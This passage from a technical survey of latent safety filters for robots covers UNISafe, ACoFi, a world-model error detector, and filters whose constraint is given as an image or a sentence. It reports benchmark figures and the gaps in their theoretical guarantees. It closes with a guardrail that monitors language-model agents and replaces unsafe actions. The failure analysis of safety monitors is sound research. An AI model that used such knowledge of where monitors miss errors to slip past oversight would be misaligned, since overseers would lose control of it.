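Adjusting the encoder while training the critic reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, though on one driving task it usually made the car reach its goal less often. It also changes the latent coordinates, so the old dynamics network no longer fits and the filter has to rely on $Q(z,a_{\text{prop}})$ alone. Relying on the critic alone can be an advantage when the dynamics network predicts poorly. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. With the R3M encoder left unadjusted, the filter averaged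 8.1 violations per run when it predicted the next state and 1.9 when it used the critic directly. The average without a filter was 5.0, so filtering with poor predictions made the robot less safe.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Missing training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous case, in which the filter is too permissive. Its world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, the predicted image suddenly showed the car somewhere safe.

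Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. It measures their disagreement $u$ as the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones, which removes most of the effect of noise. The margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\},$$

with a scaling constant $\kappa>0$. A state reached by a step with disagreement above $\epsilon_u$ therefore counts as a failure, and the critic learns to avoid situations that lead to such steps.

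UNISafe sets the threshold $\epsilon_u$ by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most a chosen share of the steps in a new trajectory of the same kind will exceed $\epsilon_u$. The guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps the method misses.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting conditions. In the last row, the disagreement measure also includes noise.

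| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter but intervened about five times as often. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, it also reduced failures in replays of 50 recorded motions that had made the tower collapse.

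### Adapting the switching threshold

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the critic unchanged and adjust the threshold while the robot is running. After each step, their method, ACoFi, uses the new observation to compute the right-hand side of the discounted equation, $R_t$. If the critic's estimate $Q(z_t,a_t)$ was higher than $R_t$, it was too optimistic by the difference. Adaptive conformal prediction turns these differences into a margin $q_t$ that grows after misses, with a target miss rate of $\alpha$. ACoFi applies the proposed action only if

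$$Q(z_t,a_{\text{prop}})\ge q_t+\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)\ell(z_t).$$

The theorem concerns the lower bound

$$B_t=\frac{Q(z_t,a_t)-q_t-(1-\gamma)\ell(z_t)}{\gamma}.$$

In the long run, the learned value of the next state is at least $B_t$ in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all steps. The switching rule accepts a proposed action only if $B_t \ge \epsilon$. Accepted actions therefore lead to a learned value below $\epsilon$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

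This guarantee concerns the learned value function, not collisions, so a crash does not count as a miss if the critic assigns a high value to the state just before it. It also does not cover the emergency controller. Huriot and colleagues also state the limit as a share of the steps that use proposed actions, but the theorem does not imply this. In one of their tests with $\alpha=0.2$, the emergency controller acted in 42% of steps. If all the misses fell in the other 58%, the miss rate there could be about 35%.

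The experiments have the same limitation, because the reported violations are steps at which the learned value was too low. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, there were 287 such steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at $\alpha=0.2$. The car reached an average of 5.9, 1.2 and 1.2 goals respectively. By the critic's measure, ACoFi was much safer than a fixed threshold while reaching as many goals, but the figures do not measure how often the car hit something.

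### Growing more pessimistic when predictions fail

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that UNISafe and ACoFi can both miss a world model's errors. They trained a world model of a car on normal ground and then made the car move 1.5 times as fast in one zone. UNISafe's ensemble did not flag the error because its networks all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's margin did not reflect the error either, because it compares two estimates from a critic trained on the wrong dynamics, and these remained consistent with each other. The car collided under both filters.

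Their own filter compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the one the encoder computes from the next image, $z_t$. The distance between them rose sharply when the car entered the fast zone. Adaptive conformal prediction converts recent distances into a radius $q_{t+1}$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min\big\{V(z):\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})\big\}.$$

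The cap $q_{\max}$ comes from recorded trajectories and keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no real situation. In the test, the value fell soon enough for the emergency controller to steer around the obstacle.

The theorem limits how often the measured distance exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated arm, this happens in at most a fraction $0.30 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, with probability 95%. With the settings for a real arm, the limit is $0.45 + 17/T$, with probability 75%. For 100 steps, these limits are 47% and 62%, which are too weak to explain the filter's performance. They also rely on new trajectories resembling the recorded ones, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. The theorem does not cover errors in the classifier or the critic.

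In the hardware test, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and missing the bin counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 successes under each of three conditions. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter worked well. When the world model received images ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step, which is still short enough for control at 15 Hz.

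In one simulated comparison, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, and the researchers altered the timing of the model or the images. UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter but often left the arm stuck in states it classified as unfamiliar. The new filter, like the run-time check in Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor tests, reacts to errors only after they occur, so it may have too little time to respond to a sudden change right next to an obstacle.

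### Constraints given as an image or a sentence

A latent filter normally enforces only the constraint its classifier was trained on. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of an unwanted outcome while the robot is operating. The margin is the negative similarity between the current latent state and the latent state of the image. During training, the critic receives random images from the data set as constraints, so it learns to avoid the outcome shown in whichever image it is given.

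Comparing raw latent states worked poorly because images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small network on labelled pairs to extract the relevant features, such as position. In a simulated driving task, this raised the accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe states from 76% to 94%, compared with 97% for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. Conformal prediction determines how similar a state may be to the image before it counts as a failure, but this calibration does not cover errors in the critic.

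On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the filter detected a forbidden region halfway between two others, while three separately trained filters all missed it. The filter has been shown to work only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". Its critic receives features from the vision-language part of a pretrained robot policy, which processes the camera images and the sentence together. In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block past such objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, but successful deliveries fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%.

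The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate test of the block task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and an object the sentence did not mention in 74%. The gap was much smaller with objects the critic had not seen in training, at 52% and 60%.

These critics learned from exact distances in the simulator, which are not available for constraints such as "do not spill". Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label failures instead. Of the eleven models they tested, the one with the highest overall accuracy detected 56% of failures and recognised 95% of safe images. Another detected 86% of failures but flagged 64% of safe images. A critic trained on the first model's labels would learn to treat many failures as safe, and one trained on the second's would learn to avoid harmless states.

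*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) extends latent safety filters to agents built on language models. Existing guardrails mostly check a model's inputs and outputs and refuse those that look unsafe. The paper argues that harm often develops over a sequence of actions, so a guardrail should predict an action's consequences and replace the action with a safe alternative if necessary. The latent state represents the agent's text-based view of the world, and the filter learns its safety monitor and recovery policy from the outcomes of the agent's actions, such as collisions.
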